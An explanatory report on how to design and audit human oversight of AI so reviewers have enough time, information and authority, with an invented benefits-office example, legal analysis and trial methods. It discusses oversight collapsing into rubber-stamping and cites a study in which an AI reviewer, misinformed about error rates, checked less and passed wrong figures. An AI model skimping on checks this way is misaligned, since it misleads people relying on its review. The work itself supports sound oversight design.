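# Designing and auditing human oversight of AI that people have the time and means to perform

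## When a person can oversee an AI system and when they cannot

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system and steps in where needed to reduce the harm it may do. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many organisations require it in their own policies. A common rule is that a person must approve certain kinds of decisions before they take effect. Such a rule does not ensure that the person has the time, the information and the power to do anything useful.

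In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI system that recommends refusing 600 claims a day, and 3% of those recommendations, or 18, are wrong. Office policy requires one of ten reviewers to approve each refusal. Each reviewer has six hours a day for this, so together they have 3,600 minutes, or six minutes a case. A proper review takes ten minutes on average and catches 80% of the wrong refusals, while a six-minute review catches 50%. The reviewers therefore find nine of the 18 errors, and the other nine people wrongly go without a benefit each day, with a reviewer's approval on file. Everyone has followed the policy, but properly reviewing every case would take 6,000 minutes a day, 2,400 more than the reviewers have.

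### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. It measures effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the number of decisions an office's staff approved does not show whether their oversight is effective.

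A person can oversee an AI system's action before it happens, while it happens or afterwards. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists all three options in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar. In approval, often called "human in the loop", the system waits for a person to say yes before it acts. In monitoring, or "human on the loop", a person watches the system run and can stop or correct it. In later review, a person examines an existing output, perhaps because someone has contested it.

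Lack of time causes different problems for each kind of oversight. When a person must approve each decision, cases queue up and the reviewer is pressed to spend less time on each one. Someone who monitors a system as it runs has to keep up with it, and the safety driver of a self-driving car may have only seconds to react. Someone who reviews decisions afterwards can spend an hour on a claim, but by then the claimant may have missed a rent payment.

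Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" mainly for later review and governance. By this definition, the benefits reviewers exercise control. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" for both, which is more convenient here because a shortage of time can undermine either.

Approval works poorly for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approving each of an agent's actions impossible by construction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default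 in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so one would expect a rate this high whether users were careful or inattentive.

Oversight is *feasible* when a competent person could carry it out to the stated standard with the time, information and authority given. Feasibility is a property of the job, whereas effectiveness also depends on the person, since a careless reviewer can do a feasible job badly. If the job is infeasible, even a diligent reviewer cannot meet the standard. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but mostly do not address whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision point.

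### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used account of effective oversight. It sets four conditions for the person overseeing a system, each of them necessary and all four together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person can lack any one of these while having the other three.

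*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a danger and wants to avert it, but whose stop button does not work. Rules can also take this power away. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled Medicaid recipients would get. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services removed that discretion and began using an algorithm, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported. The change affected about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). A nurse who knew that a patient needed more hours could no longer award them. A judge later barred the state from using the algorithm because the state had given too little public notice. Even then, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, a federal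 official wrote that the state could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours.

*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could be done about it. Technicians operating the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, lacked it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a technician who rapidly typed a certain incorrect series of commands caused the machine to release a dose while the display showed that it had delivered none. The technician then gave another. The technician was at the controls and meant well, but could learn of the fault only from patients' reports of pain. The machine delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents.

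Sterz and colleagues use *self-control* to mean the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders however good the controls and display are. Severe lack of sleep would have the same effect.

*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may know exactly how it works, have full power over its output, and use both to disadvantage applicants of colour. Milder cases are more common. A personnel manager whose main task is to invite the strongest candidates has a reason to ignore unfairness if correcting it means inviting people who seem weaker on paper.

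The reviewers in the benefits office can reject a recommendation, and we can assume that they are alert and want to get it right. But they lack adequate epistemic access, because six minutes is too short to take in the facts in the file. Sterz and colleagues identify time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power, such as when a person has only a split second to override the system's output (to reject, change or reverse it).

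How much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the context, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the term vague. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. An office can therefore use the four conditions to diagnose what is wrong with a reviewer's position, but not to determine whether six minutes, or eight, would be enough.

### Authority without capacity

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) offers a more quantitative model. It describes software teams in which AI agents write code and a human reviewer must approve each change, but it applies to any costly or irreversible decision that needs an individual's approval.

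The model distinguishes authority from capacity, which job descriptions tend to conflate. A person has *authority* over a decision if the organisation gives them the formal right to make it, whether or not they understand it. They have *capacity* for the decision if, in the time available, they can work out what went into it, how the system got from there to the result, and how it might have gone wrong. Even an expert lacks capacity without time, attention and access to the underlying material. Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where a decision goes through and nobody had both authority and capacity.

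G is the rate at which decisions needing approval arise, and H is the rate at which people can meaningfully verify them. When G is no greater than H, reviewers with the authority to approve decisions also have the capacity to understand them. Once G exceeds H, reviewers have less time for each decision and verify it less well. When G is far above H, approval becomes a ritual. Reviewers still sign, but they rely on substitutes for understanding, such as a passed automated test. In the benefits office, G is 600 decisions a day. Reviewers have 3,600 minutes a day and each review takes ten minutes, so H is 360 and G is about 1.7 times H.

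Whether 1.7 is bad or hopeless depends on the threshold τ in Romanchuk and Bondar's model, which is open to doubt. They say that when G exceeds τ times H, verification stops working as a basis for decisions in a "phase transition", not by a gradual loss of quality. They do not measure τ and say that their argument does not require it. They can show without a measurement that some value of G is too high for any fixed H, but this does not show that the decline is sudden. If reviewers share their time equally among cases, the minutes per case fall smoothly as G rises, and the quality of review collapses at one point only if a review shorter than some minimum is worth nothing. That may be true for a proof or tightly interlocking code. It is less plausible for a benefits file, where a hurried reviewer can still notice that the income figure belongs to someone else.

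Other models of the same squeeze have no cliff in them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from the constraint that the number of items times the reviewing time per item must not exceed the reviewing time available. Beyond that point some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and either way the chance of detecting an error falls. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of outputs that someone or something can check:

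share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG), up to a maximum of 1

Here m is the share of checking a machine can do, V is the human checking capacity, κ is the human effort each output takes, and G is again the volume. Without machine checking, the benefits office can properly check 3,600 / (10 × 600), or 60%, of its cases. If the volume doubled, it could properly check only 30%.

How reviewers divide their time may make little difference to how many errors they catch. With the invented figures, if they review 360 randomly chosen cases properly and approve the other 240 unread, they catch 80% of the errors in 60% of the cases, or 48% of all errors. If they spend six minutes on every case, they catch 50%.

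Naito's constraint is as uncalibrated as τ, but Naito cites some evidence on the time given to each item. When patent examiners get a promotion that cuts the hours allotted to each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less valid. This looks like a gradual decline, though the evidence cannot rule out a collapse under much heavier loads. Individual reviewers may also stop checking abruptly. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a tight time limit can make it rational for workers who are poor at checking to accept the AI's output outright. In a staff of mixed ability, each person would reach that point at a different load, so the office's overall performance could still decline gradually.

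If oversight failed suddenly at a certain caseload, managers could load reviewers almost to that point with little harm. But it declines gradually, so every case beyond capacity adds to the missed errors, and oversight never visibly stops on a particular day. It can even seem to improve because, as Naito notes, institutions observe only the errors that someone detects. At six minutes a case, the benefits office records nine corrections a day, where proper reviews would have produced about 14. A manager who saw the number drop from 14 to nine might conclude that the AI had become more accurate.

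The overload also tends not to correct itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying the result does not, so organisations have a steady incentive to deploy systems without checking the results. Romanchuk and Bondar also expect the gap to persist despite better tools and training, and even with additional automated checks. In their view, better tools and training at most move the threshold.

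### Who takes the blame

Sterz and colleagues also conclude that three of their four conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A reviewer who lacked one of these through no fault of their own is therefore not to blame for an error that got through, though in practice such reviewers are often blamed anyway.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish calls the nearest human operator in a complex automated system a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the moral and legal blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator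 of the relevant water level, and the operators had to infer it from a tank that gave a false indication.

In another case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The safety driver was later charged with negligent homicide (*Unsafe at any AUC*, 2026).

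Elish allows that such operators can be at fault. The Three Mile Island crew made real mistakes, and the Uber driver may have been looking at a phone. But Elish argues that people focus on the last person in the chain and overlook those who designed that person's position. This does not always happen. After the Therac-25 accidents, the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because months of inquiry had passed before the public heard of the accidents, and because the technicians could not have known of the fault.

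Elish draws on a few famous accidents and American press coverage, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a study of control-room operators, provides some support. In two of its scenarios, the operators followed the automated alerts, which was the best they could do. By the study's measure their causal contribution was zero, yet senior managers saw them as much more responsible than that. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) proposes a fairer test, which is close to the conditions of Sterz and colleagues. Blaming a person is unfair unless they could practically have acted differently and adequately understood the situation, even though the nearest operator is often the easiest to sue.

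Under this test, the benefits office would be failing its reviewers. An approval looks the same on file whether the reviewer read the case for ten minutes or ten seconds. When a claimant complains about a refusal, the file shows which reviewer approved it but not who decided to give ten people 600 cases a day.

### What an organisation can set

That decision was a choice, and so are most of the conditions under which reviewers work. Four quantities are largely in the organisation's hands.

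*Review volume* is the number of outputs or actions that need a person's decision in a given period. The organisation sets it by deciding which outputs go to a person and how fast the system may produce them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the system down, pause its less urgent work or add reviewers.

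*Access to reasons* is how much of the basis for an output the reviewer can see, and how quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for the system's confidence, the factors behind its output and its known limits to be available at the moment of decision. Their availability affects how long a case takes. If the benefits reviewer has to open four databases to find out why the system recommended a refusal, the search uses up much of the six minutes before the reviewer can start judging the case.

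*Workload* is the demand that the volume of cases places on one person over a day. It depends on how much of the available time the cases fill, how long the person works without a break, and what other duties they have. Two offices with the same average minutes per case can have different workloads if one spreads the cases evenly and the other sends them all after lunch. Workload affects self-control as well as knowledge, since a tired reviewer can have the whole file open and take in little of it.

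*Override burden* is the extra time, paperwork, permission or personal risk involved in overriding an output rather than approving it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand if they think they could not justify rejecting it. If approval takes one click but an override requires a written explanation, a reviewer with six minutes per case has less time for the next claimant after each override.

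## Writing down the reviewer's job and what the law requires of it

An organisation cannot tell whether its reviewers have too many cases until it has decided what a review should achieve. The rule that "a human reviews the output" does not define this, so even a ten-second glance at each file would comply. A useful job description sets a standard clear enough for an outsider to tell if the organisation has failed to meet it.

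### A specification for the benefits office

At a minimum, the description should state which errors the reviewer has to catch, what share of them, and by what deadline. It should also state what evidence the reviewer will work from, what powers they have, and who takes over when they are absent. The table does this for the invented benefits office, using invented details.

| Entry | What the benefits office writes down (invented) |
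|---|---|
| Errors to catch | Refusals that the claimant's file or the benefit rules do not support, such as one based on another person's income |
| Catch rate | At least 80% of wrong refusals, averaged over a month |
| Wrong reversals | No more than 1% of correct refusals |
| Deadline | Two working days after the recommendation, and always before the refusal letter goes out |
| Evidence | The claim form, the supporting documents, the system's grounds and the rule it applied, with ten minutes on average to examine them |
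| Powers | Grant the claim, correct a fact and rerun the system, ask the claimant for a document, or pass the case to a senior colleague, who can also pause the system |
| Absence | A named and trained deputy takes the cases. If there is no deputy, the refusals wait, and none takes effect unreviewed |

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct. It is a poor standard on its own, because a reviewer who overturned all 600 refusals would catch all 18 errors. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. Someone who steps in on weaker evidence catches more errors but also overturns more correct decisions, so the office must also limit wrong reversals.

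That limit matters because the office has 582 correct refusals a day and only 18 wrong ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors and wrongly reverse 1% of the correct refusals, about four errors get through and they add about six of their own. That makes roughly ten errors, well below the system's 18. If they wrongly reversed 3%, they would add about 17 errors, and the office would make more mistakes with reviewers than without them. The office might still prefer this, since refusing someone who is entitled to money usually does more harm than paying someone who is not, but it should make that choice openly.

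The office averages over a month because daily scores vary too much by chance. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors on average would catch about 14 of the 18 errors on a typical day, but they might catch 11 on one day and 17 on another. Over 20 working days there are 360 wrong refusals, and the same reviewers would score between about 76% and 84% in 19 months out of 20. To calculate these scores, the office needs an independent way to find out which refusals were wrong.

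Writing the entries down also shows that no one with 60 cases and six hours a day has time to meet this specification. A manager who signs it has to reduce the number of cases, add reviewers or accept a lower catch rate, and the record then shows who made that decision.

### Whether the reviewer can use the powers

A power in a job description may be useless in practice. According to Gaube and colleagues, intervening requires a capable overseer and a feasible intervention. Their account of capability largely overlaps with the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. An intervention is feasible if it is available at that moment and would address the risk. Feasibility depends on how much effort the intervention takes, how often people need it, what it costs and how urgent the matter is.

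The benefits office fails this test on one of its own entries. Reviewers may ask a claimant for a missing document, but the deadline is two days and a claimant might take ten to send it. Unless the office pauses the deadline while it waits, a reviewer who asks for the document will miss the deadline, and most will learn not to ask. Waiting is also hard on a claimant with rent to pay, so the office might have to decide whether to pay something in the meantime.

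The evidence entry needs a similar check. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers must have the relevant information and be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. A reviewer with six minutes may never reach a payslip on page 40 of a file, even though it is available.

Some errors also need to be fixed by someone other than the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or others look for patterns and repair the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. If the benefits system misreads a new type of payslip, a reviewer can spend limited time correcting the same mistake 50 times without removing its cause, which a developer could fix once. The specification should therefore name who receives reports of repeated errors and set a deadline for their response.

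Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording all this, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing out the roles revealed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. This suggests that filling in the template can help organisations find gaps on paper, but not that they then catch more errors. The template has entries for resource limits and measurable results, but no separate entry for the number of cases or the minutes each one takes, so an office could complete it without comparing the time required with the time available.

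### How much the reviewer can change

The powers entry also determines what kind of oversight the office has. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify arrangements by how much a person's answers can change the result. They borrow the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. It is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version, the source is a person. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results.

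In *trivial monitoring*, the program requests no real input, and the person can only let it continue or stop it. In *endpoint action*, it requests input exactly once, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. In *involved interaction*, it requests input more than once, perhaps without any fixed limit, and the person and machine take turns. Their example is a route planner, which might offer one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the choice of destination onwards.

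What happens after an override determines which of these the benefits office has. If reviewers can only approve or reject a refusal, and rejecting it means that the office pays the claim, the reviewer's answer decides the outcome, and this is endpoint action. If a rejected refusal goes back to the system, which may produce the same refusal again, this is trivial monitoring, although the reviewer's screen looks identical. A reviewer who can correct the income figure and rerun the assessment has an involved interaction. So an office that writes only "the reviewer may reject the recommendation" has not specified what power the reviewer has.

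Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety and transparency, because each real question shows the person something of what the system is doing. They also note that the more the person and the system take turns, the harder it becomes to say who was responsible for the result. Their model leaves out the reviewer's time, since the outside source answers instantly. With a real reviewer, five exchanges could easily take more than ten minutes. Chiodo and colleagues do recognise that people, unlike abstract oracles, have practical limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are in principle equivalent to one choice from about a million options, but only the questions are practical for a person. The benefits office would probably do best to give every reviewer the fuller powers and expect them to need these in a minority of cases.

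They also observe that, in common designs, the person can correct an output but cannot abandon the task. That person must be as good at the task as the machine, whereas recognising that something is wrong often takes less skill. This is why the invented specification lets a reviewer pass a case on. A reviewer who can see that the figures do not add up, but cannot work out the right award in ten minutes, does not have to approve the refusal.

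### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

None of the binding European or British rules discussed here sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a catch rate, but some can still make a lack of capacity unlawful. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies. Its Article 22 bars organisations, with certain exceptions, from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a benefit.

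An organisation cannot avoid this rule by fabricating human involvement. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes European guidelines on this point, which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". If the benefits reviewers signed refusals without reading them, the office would be making automated decisions and would need one of the exceptions to do so lawfully.

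The EU's Court of Justice interpreted automated decisions broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to a summary in a document of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, a decision on a person's application counts as automated if it depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score, even when a human makes the final decision.

It is unclear how these tests apply to a review that is hurried but real. The benefits office's six-minute reviews save nine people a day from a wrong decision, so they would be hard to call a token gesture. The reviewers follow the system in more than 98% of cases, but this is weak evidence that decisions depend mainly on the system, since perfect reviewers would follow it in 97%. A court would have to look at what reviewers did with each case and what they could have done. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges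 that "meaningful" has no full definition, and quotes legal researchers who found few precedents. The token-gesture test is best treated as a minimum, because an office can pass it and still miss half of its errors.

According to the regulator's guide, a meaningful review requires the reviewer, whom it calls an assessor, to consider all the data relevant to the decision, which can include facts that the system never processed. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and an assessor notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. If the assessor cannot take such facts into account, the review may not be meaningful, and the decision could still count as solely automated. Assessors sometimes have to contact the person to learn these facts,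 so an office that measures only the time spent reading the file will underestimate how long a review takes.

An organisation must also be able to prove that its reviews are meaningful. According to a policy response in the Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, the regulator told the Dutch tax authority it was concerned that meaningful human intervention did not always follow when an automated tool selected someone, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to show that it did. A written specification of the reviewer's job, with records of whether reviewers met it, would help an office answer such a complaint.

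The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what does or does not count as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026, but this explains the law and cannot add a binding caseload limit.

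### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act contains more specific duties on human oversight, but they do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how organisations use them, such as those that assess eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already in use by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the benefits office leaves its existing system as it is, it has until then to comply.

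Two articles of the European Union's AI Act matter most for the reviewer. Article 14 mainly covers the provider, which develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a way that enables them to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

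The only number in Article 14 is the minimum of two competent people who must separately verify an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it. There may be exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. Neither article covers caseload or time per case.

One can still argue that the Act requires enough time. A reviewer with six minutes for a ten-minute job cannot oversee the system effectively, and time is an obvious form of support. The counterargument is that Article 14 is largely about the system as the provider supplies it, and understaffing reviews does not change the system's design. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. But that freedom is for carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated, so it does not let the deployer ignore them.

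A provider could make a time limit binding by putting it in the instructions for use, without waiting for a court to interpret "support". Article 14 lets the provider identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions. The provider could state, for example, that a review takes ten minutes on average and that no reviewer should get more than 36 cases in six hours. Few providers will volunteer this, since it makes their product look expensive, but a public authority could demand it when it buys the system.

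Many deployers seem to expect much less of themselves. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that assume an organisational chart documents their human oversight, though a chart can show only who has authority, not whether they have the capacity to use it.

The Act names one psychological problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Article 14 requires that overseers can "remain aware" of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this doesn't deal adequately with its causes in the system's design and the setting in which people use it. The objection is only partly fair on design, because Article 14 also calls for suitable interface tools. It is stronger on the setting, because the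 deployer controls caseload, targets and how much trouble it is to override the system, and the Act offers little on these beyond "support". For example, the benefits reviewers could complete a course on automation bias and still have 60 files to review each day.

Technical standards may eventually supply more detail. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international project ISO/IEC 42105 is meant to provide guidance on human oversight. These standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows a European standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply. They have been slow to arrive, and the EU gave the delay as one reason for postponing the Act's duties. The July amendment also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on both Article 14 and Article 26, which would be a natural place to explain whether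 "necessary support" includes enough time.

### Guidance that mentions workload

Regulators' guidance addresses workload more directly, but it is not binding. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens included sections on timing and workload in its March 2025 consultation draft. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reported that the regulator named time constraints as a factor that can significantly affect decisions. The final guide followed on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists manageable workloads, appropriate timing, real authority to override and monitoring of override rates among the guide's requirements.

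The regulator described its draft as a tool, not a checklist, and expected some of the questions not to fit every process, so calling them requirements would be too strong. The Dutch government's notice, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), likewise describes the final guide as a set of examples and questions. An office would not break the law merely by ignoring the advice on workload, but it might find it harder to argue that its reviews were meaningful under the GDPR.

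The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, goes further in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026. The checklist builds on a longer 2025 report about common misconceptions of human oversight, and it includes a maximum workload quota for each shift. Operators should have no other tasks while overseeing a system, and those who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions should have "cool-down" periods. Operators' task descriptions should state that they can override the system, and they should be able to halt it without fear of reprisal. EU institutions can use the checklist to assess themselves, but the EDPS did not design it as a formal test of compliance.

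Some of the checklist's items draw on the same staff time. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects. If the benefits office did this for all its refusals, it would need 1,200 reviews a day. Doing them properly would take 12,000 minutes, and its staff have 3,600. Without more reviewers, the time for each review would fall from six minutes to three. A manager who followed this item but not the one on the workload quota could leave claimants worse protected than before.

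The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to compensate for a poor system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation should deal with the problem before putting it into service. Eighteen wrong refusals a day may not count as "frequent", since they are only 3% of the cases, but the office should try to reduce that number before it asks ten people to find the errors.

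The checklist gives no figure for the workload quota, and no single figure could suit both benefit claims and medical scans. Each office has to derive its own from the specification. The invented office's quota of 36 cases per reviewer assumes ten minutes a case, so if that estimate is wrong, the quota is too.

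## Measuring how long a proper review takes

The benefits office can't check its ten-minute estimate by looking up how long its reviewers take now. The records would show an average of six minutes, but that is just the reviewers' available time divided by the number of cases, and it would fall to four minutes at 900 cases a day. Using this average as the time a review needs would be circular, because rushed reviewers fit their reviews into the time they have.

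### Why current practice is a poor guide

People who have too much to check lower their standards, often without anyone deciding they should. *Like drinking from a firehose* (Tate and Yang, 2026) describes experts who review AI-written documents. A colleague can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but the expert needs hours to review it. Reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they cannot keep up.

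Something similar may have happened in software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked code review in open-source AI projects from early 2024 to June 2026. Among changes with no sign of AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate, and to 36% for changes made with AI. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less care, since the code may have become better or just longer. Still, a standard based on how long these reviewers took in 2026 could be too short, because they may already have been reviewing less carefully.

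Existing records can also mislead about whether extra time helps. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) found that when people judged where a pictured person was looking, they were less likely to be right the longer they took. This is likely because hard cases take longer and people still often get them wrong. An office that compared its own quick and slow reviews might wrongly conclude that slow reviewing causes mistakes. It would need to vary review time deliberately to measure the effect.

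Many plans assume a review time instead of measuring it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food-benefit programme, assumes that checking an AI flag takes 5 minutes and also tries 2.5 and 10. In the simulation, a longer check costs more but corrects no more errors. That is acceptable for comparing costs, but a benefits office needs to know how many more errors its reviewers would catch with more time.

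### Running a timed trial

In a timed trial, competent reviewers work through cases whose correct outcomes the office knows. The office varies how much time they get and looks for the shortest average time at which they meet the specification, which is to catch 80% of wrong refusals while reversing no more than 1% of correct ones. The office has to set the specification first, because the time needed depends on what reviewers must find. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026), six radiologists took a median of 38 seconds to report every lesion on a liver scan, but 18 seconds to report only those that might be cancer.

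Timing each step separately shows how much of a review is spent on checking. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of a tool for checking long AI answers, timed each check from choosing an action to saving the decision, and recorded how much of that time was spent planning. The checks took 2.65 minutes on average with the tool and 3.52 without. In the benefits office, a ten-minute review might consist of two minutes opening the evidence, five comparing it with the system's grounds, two judging the claim and one recording the decision. Opening the evidence and recording the decision would take three minutes however rushed the reviewer was, so cutting the review to six minutes would cut the time for comparing and judging from seven minutes to three.

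The trial cases should include the ordinary mix of claims, the hard ones, and many more errors than usual. A random set of 200 refusals would contain about six wrong ones, too few to measure a catch rate. With 100 wrong refusals at each time allowance, a measured rate of 80% would be accurate to within about eight percentage points, and with 30 only to within about 14. The office should include some errors that its reviewers missed, because the ones they caught are those that people can catch in six minutes. Senior staff could find missed errors by re-examining a random sample of approved refusals without a time limit.

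Adding extra errors to the trial may inflate the reviewers' catch rate, because reviewers who find a mistake in every third file will probably look harder than they would if they expected one in 33. The office can reduce this effect by mixing the trial cases into ordinary work. When it calculates the average review time, it should also weight the times for correct and wrong refusals by their real shares, 97% and 3%.

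Reviewers' beliefs about the system's accuracy may also affect how thoroughly they check its work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) told an AI reviewer that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were. It checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, up from none. Human reviewers may react differently, but organisers should not praise the system's accuracy just before timing a review.

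Several people should be timed, because competent reviewers work at different speeds. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, a study within a British lung-screening trial, four experienced radiologists working alone averaged between 7.0 and 12.4 minutes a case. Reviewers should also practise before they are timed, because practice can make them faster. *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training* (2022) timed 37 people reading 125 breast scans each. After the first 55 scans, the median time fell from roughly one and a half to two minutes by about 20 seconds in one group and 31 in the other.

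The office should set the time for a batch of cases rather than for each case. A ten-minute limit on every case would cut short a case that needs 30 minutes, but an average of ten minutes allows for it. One reviewer might get 120 minutes for 12 cases and another 72 minutes for the same 12, and each could divide the time as they like.

The organisers must also decide how to score cases that a reviewer does not finish. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) gave 40 volunteers 15 seconds per item to find a wrong word in an image description, with correct descriptions mixed in, and recorded time-outs as missing. *HoT* (2025) gave people two minutes to judge an AI system's reasoning and counted a time-out as a verdict that the reasoning was wrong. Either rule could overstate the benefits reviewers' accuracy. Dropping unfinished cases removes many of the hardest ones,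 and counting them as rejections credits reviewers with catching errors they never found. A rushed reviewer in the office would most likely approve the refusal, so if a reviewer runs out of time on a wrong refusal, it should count as a miss.

### From the results to a planning figure

The trial produces a catch rate for each average time. Lijo's model, which comes from the theory of searching for hidden objects, suggests the shape to expect. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With three minutes of opening and recording and a κ of about 4.3 minutes, the formula for the benefits office is:

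catch rate = 1 − e^(−(t − 3)/4.3), where t is the average review time in minutes

| Average review time (invented) | Catch rate | Wrong refusals caught, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 21% | 4 |
| 6 minutes | 50% | 9 |
| 8 minutes | 69% | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 14 |
| 13 minutes | 90% | 16 |

On this curve, every three extra minutes halve the errors that reviewers miss, so raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% takes about as much time as raising it from 60% to 80%. A real trial might give a different curve, such as one that levels off at 70% because some errors leave no trace in the file. Reviewers would then miss the specification however long they had, and the office would have to give them better evidence or promise a lower catch rate.

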